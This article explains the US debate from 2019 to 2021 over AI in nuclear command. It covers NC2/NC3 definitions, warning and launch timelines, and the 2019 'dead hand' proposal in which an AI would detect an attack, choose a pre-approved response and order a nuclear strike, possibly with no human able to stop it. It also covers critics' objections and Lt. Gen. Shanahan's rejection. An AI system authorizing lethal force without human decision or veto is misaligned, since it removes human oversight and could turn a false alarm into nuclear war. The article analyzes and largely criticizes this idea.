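# What US defense officials said about keeping AI out of nuclear command, 2019–2021

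## How US nuclear command works and where AI could enter it

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites, radars, command posts, radio links and trained crews exist to warn the president of an attack, set out the possible responses and carry an order to the forces. Between 2019 and 2021, several US defense officials spoke publicly about whether artificial intelligence (AI) should be part of this system. One of them, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office whose job was to speed the military's adoption of AI. In September 2019, he said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

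A remark like that can exclude different things because people use two of its terms loosely. "Nuclear command and control" can mean the president's authority or more than 200 separate technical systems. "AI" can mean a hand-written rule in a warning computer or a neural network trained on data.

### NC2, NC3 and the five functions

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons through an established chain of command. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. Both definitions appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019), an instruction issued five months before Shanahan spoke. Writing in retirement, Shanahan called NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means" in *Artificial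 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), and noted that people often conflate them. For example, a president weighing over the telephone whether to retaliate is exercising NC2, and the telephone is part of NC3.

The Air Force divides NC2 into five functions. One of them, force management, covers assigning and training crews and deploying, maintaining and supplying weapons. AI here would mostly predict when a part is about to fail, which *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists as one of AI's possible support tasks. A bad prediction would waste money and reduce readiness, but it seems unlikely to start a war.

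Planning means writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* calculates a weapon's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities that it works, survives an enemy strike before launch, gets through enemy defenses, and does the intended damage. The first three together give the probability that the weapon arrives. If all four were 0.9, planners could expect success about 66% of the time. AI could add a less routine step called adaptive targeting, in which software reorders the target list as new intelligence comes in (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*).

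Situation monitoring, which includes missile warning, covers collecting, assessing and passing on information about friendly forces, enemy forces, possible targets and political events. It produces far more data than people can read, so it is the obvious place to use machine learning.

The Air Force's definition of nuclear decision-making covers more than the president's choice. It includes all the assessment, review and consultation that surrounds the possible use, or even the movement, of nuclear weapons. Much of that is staff work. An official who wants AI kept out of "nuclear decision-making" might therefore mean only the president's choice, or also the work of everyone who briefs the president.

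In force direction, officers carry out a decision by preparing, sending and authenticating orders to fire, stop firing, disable or destroy weapons.

Sources divide the subject differently. The Department of Defense lists the same five as functions of NC3, which shows how easily the two terms are confused. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reproduces a different list, taken from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear weapons policy. That list begins with detecting and characterizing an attack, as does the list of four functions in Harvey's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2024). A reader of Harvey would probably associate AI in nuclear command with radars and satellites, while a reader of the Air Force's definition might think of the president.

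### From a missile warning to a launch order

A missile from Russian territory would need about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress. If the president wants to retaliate before the attack damages American missiles or the command system, every step has to happen within that time.

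The first step is detecting a launch. Satellites pick up the infrared signal of a missile's engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight (Cortino and Murphy 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The military wants both because they work on different physical principles, so a fault or a trick of the light that causes an error in one is unlikely to affect the other. Software has been detecting launches for decades.

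Analysts then combine the sensor reports with intelligence to assess whether the signal is an attack. Automated displays show the events, and officers confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, judges how likely it is that North America is under attack. The warning team in Colorado has three minutes to reach its verdict, according to a radio report by Welna (2017) with the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair. A machine-learning model could fuse the radar, infrared and intelligence data and estimate the probability that the attack is real. Saltini and colleagues expect such fusion to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation. That would be valuable, since the United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. But if the model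 gave a confident but wrong answer in the second minute, the team would have very little time to challenge it.

If the warning stands, the Pentagon's war room sets up an emergency call connecting the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior advisers. The head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. Software could make recommendations at this point by ranking the options or estimating how the enemy would respond to each. The president can choose among prepared plans in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close by, or ask STRATCOM for an alternative if there is time.

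The president then decides whether to order a launch. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Blair's figure in Welna's report was about one minute, possibly because he counted only the choice itself. No adviser or vote of Congress can overrule the order. Software that took this step would be authorizing a launch, so people discussing the idea tend to bring up the Soviet Perimeter system, or "dead hand".

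To send a launch order, the president first proves his or her identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit". According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020), the order then goes through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders and on to the crews. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), which draws on a STRATCOM instruction from June 2020, lists the crews' next steps: they receive the message, decode it, validate and authenticate it, and enter the codes that unlock the weapons. Blair estimated that land-based missiles would fire within two minutes of an order for immediate launch and submarines within fifteen, with no way to call the missiles back. Software could help find a working path for the message through jammed or half-destroyed networks, a job that Saltini and colleagues think humans cannot do fast enough. Such software would not give advice or make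 decisions, but a fault in it could still delay or lose the order.

This is the most hurried case. The president could also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines would probably survive a first strike. Some crises would build over days or weeks, which would reduce the time pressure on the final choice but also give software that sorts intelligence much longer to shape what leaders believe before any launch.

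### What counted as AI in 2019

Computers came into air defense in the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked early warning to the centers that controlled interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Missile warning came to depend on rule-based automation, in which engineers write the rules and the program applies them. For example, the program reports a launch if an object's heat signal and path match certain values. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test the program thoroughly and trace any mistake to a rule. Mishra and Reiner, who count this as AI, write that the warning software identifies a launch, works out the missile's trajectory and passes the result to human operators, who validate it.

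Machine learning replaces most of the hand-written rules with a large set of examples, and the program adjusts itself until its answers fit them. Deep learning, which is behind most of the recent progress, uses neural networks with many layers. It can recognize objects, speech or signals that nobody could describe in a list of rules. But engineers often cannot explain a particular answer, and the program may fail on a case unlike its examples. A nuclear war would be such a case. Shanahan points out that nuclear weapons have been used in conflict only twice, and that there have been few crises in which leaders may have seriously considered using them again.

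Machine learning was new to the field in 2019. Nuclear planners had long preferred systems whose logic they could predict and verify, but practice was already changing. By early 2021, NORAD was using its Pathfinder program to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors.

The double meaning of "AI" still causes confusion. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That same month Mishra and Reiner wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Both statements can be true only if Shanahan meant newer systems that learn, which is probably also the best reading of what most officials said in 2019. Keeping a promise to use no AI at all would have required removing warning software that the United States had relied on since the Cold War.

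Officials often describe limits on AI by saying whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop." With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given step until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. If software drafted a launch order and the officer at the console froze, the order would go out only in the second arrangement. With only minutes available, the ability to intervene may provide little protection.

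Whether a human is in the loop depends on which step is meant. A human can be in the loop for the launch order while software decides, unsupervised, which sensor reports that person sees. Cortino and Murphy describe the idea behind "human in the loop" as keeping humans the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers over lethal force. That description fits the launch decision well but is rather vague about the steps between the sensors and that decision.

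### Who was responsible, and why the system needed rebuilding

The JAIC's task was to spread AI through the Defense Department. Shanahan could keep his own office away from nuclear work and argue in public, but STRATCOM set the requirements for NC3. In July 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs put STRATCOM's commander in charge of the NC3 enterprise, with more responsibility for operations, requirements and systems engineering. A new NC3 Enterprise Center under the commander coordinated the work.

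In U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with the Defense Writers Group* (2021), Adm. Charles Richard, then the commander of STRATCOM, compared the center to "the conductor of a big orchestra" and said it was responsible for 204 systems. Its director, Rear Adm. Ronald Fritzemeier, added that it was not a program office and would not acquire anything. An under secretary of defense was responsible for acquisition and programming. The Air Force, the Navy and the other services turned STRATCOM's operational requirements into technical ones and built the systems. If a new satellite was going to carry nuclear messages, for instance, STRATCOM defined the communications it needed, and the service's program office handled the satellite itself. So STRATCOM's statements about AI and the requirements it wrote bore more directly on what NC3 would contain than anything the JAIC's director said.

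The question mattered at the time because the whole system was due for replacement. NC3 had its last significant upgrade in the 1980s. It had grown piece by piece in separate military services, and after the Cold War attention and money moved to counterterrorism. Gen. John Hyten, Richard's predecessor, told Congress in March 2019 that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force. But he said of the system's resilience, "I really can't effectively explain that to you", because its builders had put it together 50 years earlier along many different paths. He expected parts of it to need replacing in about a decade. According to Richard, the Minuteman III missile, whose command system dates from the same era, was so old that some of the technical drawings no longer existed.

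NC3 faced problems besides age. Russia and China had developed weapons that threaten satellites. The old equipment was safe from hackers largely because it was isolated from the internet, but the new equipment would run on internet-like networks. Designers had built NC3 for a massive Soviet strike, while planners now also worried about a limited one from a newer nuclear power. Richard added that a number of nuclear command practices depend on assumptions about warning time, which fast new weapons put in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a budget office estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernizing NC3 from 2025 through 2034.

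Among other aims, the Pentagon wanted modernization to improve warning and attack assessment and to "advance decision support technology". Decision support is software that gathers, sorts or assesses information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. Modernization did not have to include machine learning, but decision support is the most natural way for AI to enter nuclear command.

### Three things an official might rule out

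An official who says AI should stay out of nuclear command could be ruling out any of three things, which differ widely in scope.

| What the official rules out | What that forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| AI that authorizes a launch | Software that orders nuclear use, including software that does so unless a person stops it | Software that judges whether an attack is real, or recommends a response |
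| AI that advises on a launch | Also software that assesses an attack or ranks the options for the people deciding | Software that predicts repairs or routes messages |
| Any AI anywhere in NC3 | Also maintenance and message-routing software and, read literally, the old rule-based warning programs | AI in intelligence and conventional systems outside NC3 |

The boundaries are not always clear. An alert that flags a launch on a screen in Colorado is arguably a form of advice, even if it includes no recommendation. A ban on AI throughout NC3 would not keep AI-made judgments from reaching the president because, as Shanahan later stressed, intelligence tools outside the nuclear system also shape what leaders see.

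Still, these distinctions affect what an official's statement rules out. A promise that a human will always make the decision rules out AI that authorizes a launch, but not AI that tells the human what is happening and what to do about it. "No AI in nuclear command and control" is more ambiguous. It may rule out nothing more if the speaker means NC2 in its narrow sense, the president's authority, but it would stop a good part of the modernization STRATCOM was planning if the speaker means the whole apparatus.

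## The August 2019 proposal for an automated nuclear response

On August 16, 2019, the online defense magazine War on the Rocks published Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). A dead hand is a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Lowther and McGiffin argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to a nuclear attack, and that the United States might need an AI system that could respond faster. In September, Shanahan told a conference that he had read the article and that his "immediate answer" to the proposal was no, according to Breaking Defense (2019).

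Lowther was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute. McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel who had spent 17 years in nuclear work, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Neither spoke for the government, and they added a note that the views were theirs alone. They did not describe any existing plan to build such a system. But they were close to the Air Force. They had recently designed courses on NC3 for its NC3 Center, as Lowther (2019) mentioned in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a reply to critics that October. Air University, which educates Air Force officers, also carried the whole article on its website. Their Air Force ties probably help explain why officials faced questions about the proposal.

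### Fewer minutes to respond

Lowther and McGiffin divide the response to an attack into three tasks: detecting the launch, deciding what to do and directing the forces. They call the reduction in the time available for all three "attack-time compression," and they say it has happened before. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. Each time, the United States built better sensors and communications, and its officials stayed confident that the president could act in time. Lowther and McGiffin thought the next reduction would be too large to handle this way.

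The shortest time given in Lowther and McGiffin's article is six minutes. It comes from Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said that six minutes might pass between the launch and impact of a hypersonic cruise missile. These missiles fly under power all the way to the target at about five times the speed of sound. They would cover only about 540 kilometers in six minutes, so the figure fits a missile fired from fairly close by, such as from a submarine off the coast. Lowther and McGiffin later write that a president "may have, at most, six minutes to make a decision", but Moore's figure is the missile's flight time, and detecting the missile and setting up the emergency call would leave the president less. If the missile comes from a silo in Russia, the president may have more than six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin also acknowledge that hypersonic cruise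 missiles were still in development.

Other weapons shorten the warning time because they are hard to detect. A stealthy cruise missile can fly low, hide behind hills and take a roundabout route, and a Russian firm was marketing a launcher that looks like a shipping container. Most land-attack cruise missiles fly slower than sound, according to an intelligence assessment quoted in the proposal, but even a long flight could give only a few minutes of warning. The proposal also lists two new Russian weapons. Avangard is a glide vehicle that rides up on a ballistic missile and then maneuvers toward its target at nearly 20 times the speed of sound. Poseidon is an underwater drone.

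AI would help more against some of these weapons than others. Software can speed up deciding on a response and directing forces, but it can do little about a missile that no sensor has detected. Lowther and McGiffin do not separate the problem of slow decisions from that of missed detection, so it is hard to tell how many minutes their system would save.

They were especially worried about an attack on the command system. In peacetime, the president can use the full range of communications, which they call the "thick line". After an attack, only a "thin line" of hardened links would remain. Cruise missiles could hit important NC3 sites first and leave the survivors confused and badly informed. If an enemy expected both lines to fail before the president gave an order, it might think it could strike without retaliation, which would weaken deterrence.

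### Three options, then a fourth

Before proposing an automated response, Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives. In the first, the United States would build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting new land-based missiles on trucks and trains instead of in silos. That would mean accepting many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, before responding. It would also require big changes to a modernization plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

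Alternatively, the president could strike first on intelligence that an enemy was about to attack. The article called this "antithetical to American values" but possibly better than the destruction of American society. Peter W. Singer, a senior fellow at the New America Foundation, told Motherboard that this proposal stood out more than the AI because it would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

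The remaining idea was to put Russia and China under the same time pressure by placing nuclear missiles near their borders or coasts, in the hope of pushing them to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin thought similar pressure had produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They admitted that an arms race could follow if one country refused to take part.

The fourth option was an NC3 system based on AI. At present, the warning comes first and the president decides afterward. The proposed system would reverse that order:

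1. The president decides ahead of time which response should follow which kind of attack.
2. The AI detects an attack and assesses it.
3. The AI picks the response that fits from those the president has approved.
4. The AI directs the forces to carry it out.

For example, a president might approve in advance a strike on Russian missile bases as the response to any large attack on American silos. If the system determined that such an attack was under way, it would match the attack to the approved strike and send the order, possibly before anyone had reached the president by telephone.

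The proposal would have AI authorize a launch, which is the narrowest use an official might rule out. Even if the president had approved a response in advance, perhaps months earlier, that approval would cover only a real attack, and the software alone would judge whether the attack was real. Lowther and McGiffin do not specify whether a person could stop the order, or whether the system would run all the time or only in a crisis. If an officer could cancel the launch, there would be a human on the loop. Otherwise, nobody could prevent a false warning from leading to a nuclear strike.

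They conceded that an AI that learns would be hard to build for this job, because a program can master the board game Go by playing it over and over, but nuclear war offers no such practice. Their article also contains a much milder idea, that AI was "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and finding the planned option that fits. This would be decision support, and the president would still decide after the warning. Someone could easily support this and oppose the automated system.

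### How firmly they recommended it

Lowther and McGiffin hedged much of their article. They wrote that the United States "may need" an automated system, which they admitted "might seem unfathomable". They called AI "no panacea" and said that people should not dismiss experts' fears of losing control of it. They were inconsistent about how much it would help, writing in one paragraph that an AI-based system "could overcome" attack-time compression and in the next that AI might reduce the problem "to a small degree". They concluded that the choice among the options was "not our primary concern". They mainly wanted readers to accept that the existing modernization plan did not address attack-time compression.

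The press coverage left much of this out. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on August 30, Matt Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized the proposed solution as giving AI "control over the launch button". Field listed the other options but judged that the proposal clearly seemed to favor AI. That is a fair reading, because the proposal's title calls for a dead hand. His summary makes the recommendation sound firmer than it was, but it is roughly accurate about the system, since the proposal said the AI would detect, decide and direct.

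### Comparison with Perimeter

The Soviet dead hand, Perimeter, went into service in the 1980s. Citing David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, Lowther and McGiffin describe it as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. They add that leaders would have activated it only if they feared losing control of their forces.

Other accounts say that people made the final launch decision. The Council on Foreign Relations, also drawing on Hoffman, reports that the Soviet Union considered a system in which a computer alone would order retaliation, but eventually built one in which a few duty officers deep underground would decide. According to Field, there were three officers. If the system lost touch with the military leadership and detected signs of a nuclear explosion, they were to launch small rockets that would fly across the country and send the launch signal to the remaining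 missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that Perimeter automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official. Perimeter was therefore probably less automatic than its reputation. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that the system was operational, but Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, notes that outsiders do not know its capabilities.

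Lowther and McGiffin said their system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because it would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". As Field pointed out, this means it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. This matters for safety because a nuclear explosion on a country's own territory is hard to mistake for something else, while satellites and radars have given false warnings of attack. If the accounts that place duty officers in Perimeter's bunker are right, the American system would have launched on weaker evidence than Perimeter and without anyone there to refuse.

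### Whether submarines remove the need for speed

The case for automation depends on the assumption that a president who does not respond within minutes may be unable to respond at all. Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and later a Pentagon official, disagreed, telling Field that a country with secure second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate, could probably cope with having less time. American submarines at sea could still fire hours or days after an attack, so the president would not have to act on an uncertain warning.

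Lowther and McGiffin pointed out that a second strike means someone has already suffered a first strike. This does little to support automation, because retaliating faster does not stop missiles already in the air, though it might destroy some that the enemy had held back. An automated response could save American lives mainly by deterring the attack.

Lowther's October reply has a better argument. He worries that both the thick line and the thin line would fail before leaders could evaluate the attack, choose an option and send an order. The submarines therefore make speed unnecessary only if someone with the authority to order a launch survives and can reach them.

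Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply published in War on the Rocks on September 11, proposed simpler ways to meet that condition. O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction and an Army reservist, suggested mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure and an Air Force One that can refuel in midair, which would give a president extra hours in a fairly safe place. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", as British ones do, in which each new prime minister tells the captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. Like the AI system, the letter lets a leader decide in advance. But the captain has plenty of time to establish that the attack happened, so a radar fault would not put the instructions into effect.

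O'Brien also doubted that the new weapons had changed much. On a long flight Avangard is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more time, although they would know less about where it would land. Poseidon could threaten ports but not the bomber and command base in Nebraska, and it would have trouble getting close enough to Washington. Cruise missiles from submarines near the coast could hit the capital, but they could already do that during the Cold War. O'Brien thought Russia wanted the new weapons in order to get through American missile defenses, as Vladimir Putin had openly said. This argument is persuasive about Avangard and Poseidon, but O'Brien did not discuss hypersonic cruise missiles, so the six-minute case remains largely unanswered.

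The submarine argument also depends on submarines staying hidden. Motherboard quotes a 2018 RAND report warning that AI could be destabilizing if countries merely believed it was very good at tracking missile launchers. A country that feared for its retaliatory forces might then strike first or build more weapons. Johnson adds that AI combined with autonomous sensors might endanger mobile missiles on land, which would weaken the proposal's first option. If the United States ever lost confidence in its submarines, the case for a faster response would be stronger than it was in 2019.

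Lowther and McGiffin were counting on deterrence, so it also matters whether enemies would believe a threat of automatic response. According to a later article in War on the Rocks, the theory is that an enemy has less reason to test a country's resolve if the response does not depend on anyone's nerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a version of this on more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. They randomly varied whether humans or an automated system would carry out the threat. With automation, the public was 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and the politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down. However, the politicians did not on average find the automated threat more believable.

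The experiment is modest evidence that automation helps deterrence, but it tested a different kind of threat from US retaliation for a nuclear attack. A Russian threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe, so automation could make it more credible. Most people already expect that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack if it could. Lowther and McGiffin worried that it might not be able to, which the experiment did not test.

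### What a false alarm would do

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be an error and correctly reported a false alarm. Field doubts that an AI would necessarily have done the same. The system that Lowther and McGiffin described would order a response if its software accepted the sensor data as accurate and the president had already approved a response to an attack by five missiles.

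Even a very good detector would have trouble because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system wrongly reports a convincing attack once every 50 years and a real surprise attack comes once every 1,000 years. There would then be 20 false alarms for each real attack, and an alarm would have about a 95% chance of being false. The actual rates are unknown, but waiting for more evidence has a moderate downside for a president with submarines at sea, while launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

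Engineers would also have little data to train the system on. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so, as Horowitz told Field, an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data. Nobody could know beforehand whether the simulations were similar enough to a real attack.

O'Brien objected that the data would be worst when the system needed it most. Before a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. A Go program, by contrast, always has accurate data on the position of the stones. A system that treats the loss of its sensors as a sign of nuclear attack might respond to a conventional strike on a radar with nuclear weapons, while one that ignores such losses may fail to respond to the surprise attack it was built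 for.

Letting a person veto the launch would help, but perhaps not much. Field describes an experiment with pilots who had said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterward wrongly told the researchers there had been other evidence. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system reports. Johnson cites research in which keeping a human in the loop did not seem to eliminate the bias, although people trained about it made fewer errors of some kinds. Horowitz feared that "the Petrov of the future" would not use his own judgment. The milder proposal, in which AI only assists humans, has the same problem.

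O'Brien nevertheless wanted AI in intelligence work. In 1962, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect these facts until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that linked such reports quickly could have been very valuable. O'Brien concluded that AI "should be a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself", which would rule out the automated response.

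### How the authors answered

Lowther, by then a professor at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, replied to the critics on October 4, 2019. Lowther wrote that the provocative title was meant to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that critics had turned the article into a "straw man" by treating one of four options as the whole argument. Lowther now wrote of an "artificial intelligence-informed" NC3 system, which sounds milder than one "based on" AI, but used both phrases in the reply. Lowther still found it "easily conceivable" that time pressure would force a shift to deciding before detecting, and expected AI to play a role if it did.

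Lowther argued that critics expected perfection from AI while accepting human mistakes. Lowther credited layers of safeguards, rather than perfect individuals, with preventing nuclear miscalculations and mistakes, and wrote that any AI would need the same. This is reasonable, but many of the existing layers consist of people checking a warning, which takes up the minutes that the system was supposed to save. Automated checks would be faster, but less useful if they relied on the same sensors as the system they were checking and made the same mistakes.

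Lowther and McGiffin continued to argue for the proposal. On March 28, 2024, War on the Rocks published another article by the two, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". McGiffin, who had by then helped found the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, also joined Lowther on an undated NucleCast podcast, *Enhancing Decision-Making*, to argue for an AI-enabled NC3 system "with a dead hand".

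## Shanahan's answer at Georgetown in September 2019

Shanahan rejected the dead hand proposal on September 25, 2019, about six weeks after it appeared. He was a keynote speaker at the George T. Kalaris Intelligence Conference at Georgetown University. The university's Center for Security Studies hosted that year's conference, on AI, with the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers on AI and national security, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown Research Centers Host AI Conference* (2019). CSET's director, Jason Matheny, interviewed Shanahan. Horowitz, who had criticized the proposal in Field's August article, was on a panel the same day.

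### A question from the audience

Shanahan had come mostly to talk about other subjects. *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference* (2019), a summary in Georgetown Security Studies Review, covers the origins of the JAIC, its trouble finding and labeling data, its attempt to work like a startup, and its early projects on equipment maintenance and flood damage, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *GSA Teams With Pentagon AI Shop for Centers of Excellence Program* (2019) and Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019), which are mostly about a new partnership with the General Services Administration, do not mention them either, nor does the news release CSET (2019) put out that day. The wording of the nuclear remarks comes from two people who were there: Sydney Freedberg, who reported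 them for Breaking Defense, and Michael Klare, a retired professor of peace and world security studies who works with the Arms Control Association.

Klare (2023) recalls in *Assessing the Dangers* that Shanahan spoke for 30 minutes about the benefits of military AI and then took questions. Klare said he understood the general's enthusiasm, and asked whether he had "any doubts about employing AI in computerized nuclear command-and-control systems". Shanahan replied that nobody was a stronger proponent of bringing AI into the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause", and that area was nuclear command and control.

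Klare published this account more than three years after the event, but it is probably right. Freedberg's story, dated the day of the event, has almost the same words, and they sound like a reply to someone who has just acknowledged Shanahan's enthusiasm.

It is less clear what prompted the remark about the dead hand article. Klare's question, as he reports it, does not mention the article. Shanahan's words, "I read that," suggest that someone had just mentioned it, but this could have been another questioner, Matheny or Shanahan himself. CSET put a recording of the conference online, but its event page has no transcript, and the published accounts do not include this detail.

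### What the "no" covered

Shanahan's full reply to the article was "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" Lowther and McGiffin had claimed in the title that America needs a dead hand, so he most likely meant that it does not. He was giving an opinion about what the country needs, and he did not announce a policy or say that anyone had forbidden research on such a system.

Shanahan's "no" covers only AI that authorizes a launch, not the milder idea in Lowther and McGiffin's article that AI could help humans assess an attack and choose a response.

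People could agree with Shanahan's "no" to a dead hand and still disagree about other uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise. Breaking Defense (2025) covered a later debate on whether the US nuclear enterprise should give AI a chance. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that it should. Paul Scharre, who once led the group that wrote the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, thought the risks were too great. Neither wanted AI to decide whether to launch.

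### What the "pause" covered

The "pause" covers more, though it is hard to say how much. Klare had asked about computerized systems, which are part of NC3, and Shanahan answered about nuclear command and control as a whole. He was replying to a question from the audience and probably picked up the questioner's phrase, so he may not have had the military's formal definition of NC2 in mind.

If he did mean the formal definition, the pause would cover even routine maintenance software, because the Air Force counts the maintenance of nuclear weapons and forces as part of NC2. One of the JAIC's first projects used AI to predict breakdowns in helicopter engines, and Breaking Defense described it as relatively low-risk. Shanahan is unlikely to have hesitated over a similar program for the engines of a nuclear bomber. He more likely had in mind software close to the launch decision, including software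 that advises the people making it. But he did not specify a limit, and a listener could reasonably have taken him to mean any AI in NC3.

The pause is also weaker than the "no", because a person who pauses may go ahead later. Shanahan was willing to speak in absolutes. On civilian casualties, he said that AI could reduce them but would "never" eliminate them. He used no such word about nuclear command and control in general. The pause may therefore extend to AI that advises on a launch, and possibly to all AI in NC3, but it doesn't permanently rule out any of it.

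The two remarks leave some uses of AI open. Suppose that in 2021 a contractor had offered the military a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a missile warning is real. Shanahan's "no" would not apply, because the model would not launch anything. His "pause" would apply, but only as a reason to go slowly, so an official could have bought the model after a few years of trials without contradicting anything he said at Georgetown.

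### A human decision and an immature technology

Shanahan gave two reasons for caution, according to Breaking Defense. He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision that needs to be made". He then said "we have to be very careful", referred to "the immaturity of technology today" and asked for "a lot of time to test and evaluate". Freedberg's story has ellipses where Freedberg left something out or Shanahan broke off, so it is unclear exactly how the two reasons connect.

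The remark about a human decision is an argument from principle. Nuclear command and control is not a decision, so Shanahan presumably meant the decision to use nuclear weapons. If that decision belongs to humans because of what it is, it still belongs to them however good the software becomes. Even if a warning system had proved to be wrong less often than the team in Colorado, someone who objects on principle would still want a person to decide whether to kill millions of people, and to answer for it.

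The reason from principle also seems to rule out a launch with a human only "on the loop", because such a system could send the order without anyone having decided to send it. Breaking Defense reported that "human on the loop" had become the Pentagon's standard term for human involvement with AI and weapons, partly because fields such as cyber warfare need almost instant responses.

But the principle, like any promise that a human will decide, excludes only AI that authorizes a launch. A president who picks the top option from a machine-ranked list has still made the choice. One could argue that a decision is not really human if software has shaped everything the human knows. Shanahan came close to that view in later years, but he did not express it at Georgetown.

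Immaturity is a much broader reason. It can count against AI anywhere in NC3, because unreliable software is a problem in a warning center, in a message network and on the president's screen. The objection is also temporary. Shanahan spoke of the technology "today", and people ask for time to test something because they think it might pass. Once a system passed, an official who had objected only because it was immature would no longer have a reason to object.

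Shanahan's lasting reason therefore covers only the launch decision, while his reason for keeping AI out of the rest of NC3 could stop applying. This matters more than the choice between "no" and "pause", because a reader who hears both reasons together may think he gave a permanent reason for keeping AI out of the whole system. In 2025, Shanahan put the principle more plainly, writing that the launch decision "must remain a distinctly human responsibility".

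Immaturity might remain a reason to keep AI out of nuclear command for a long time, though, because nuclear warning systems are unusually hard to test. Suppose false alarms occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. To be 95% confident that a system averages fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 years, engineers would therefore need about 3,000 years of operation without one. Running many copies at once would not help much if they all watched the same sensors. Simulations would be faster, but nobody could be sure they were realistic.

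The lack of real attacks to learn from, which Horowitz had pointed out in August, makes this worse. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, Shanahan said at the same conference that finding, cleaning and labeling data was 80% of the challenge of training the Pentagon's AI models. Better algorithms would not supply the missing data, so some of what he called immaturity could persist even if AI became very good at most other things.

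Whether a system had passed would still be a matter of judgment. Shanahan did not say what error rate would be acceptable, how long the tests should last or who would decide. Officials who felt that the time to respond to an attack was shrinking might accept much less than 3,000 years.

### "No AI for Nuclear Command & Control"

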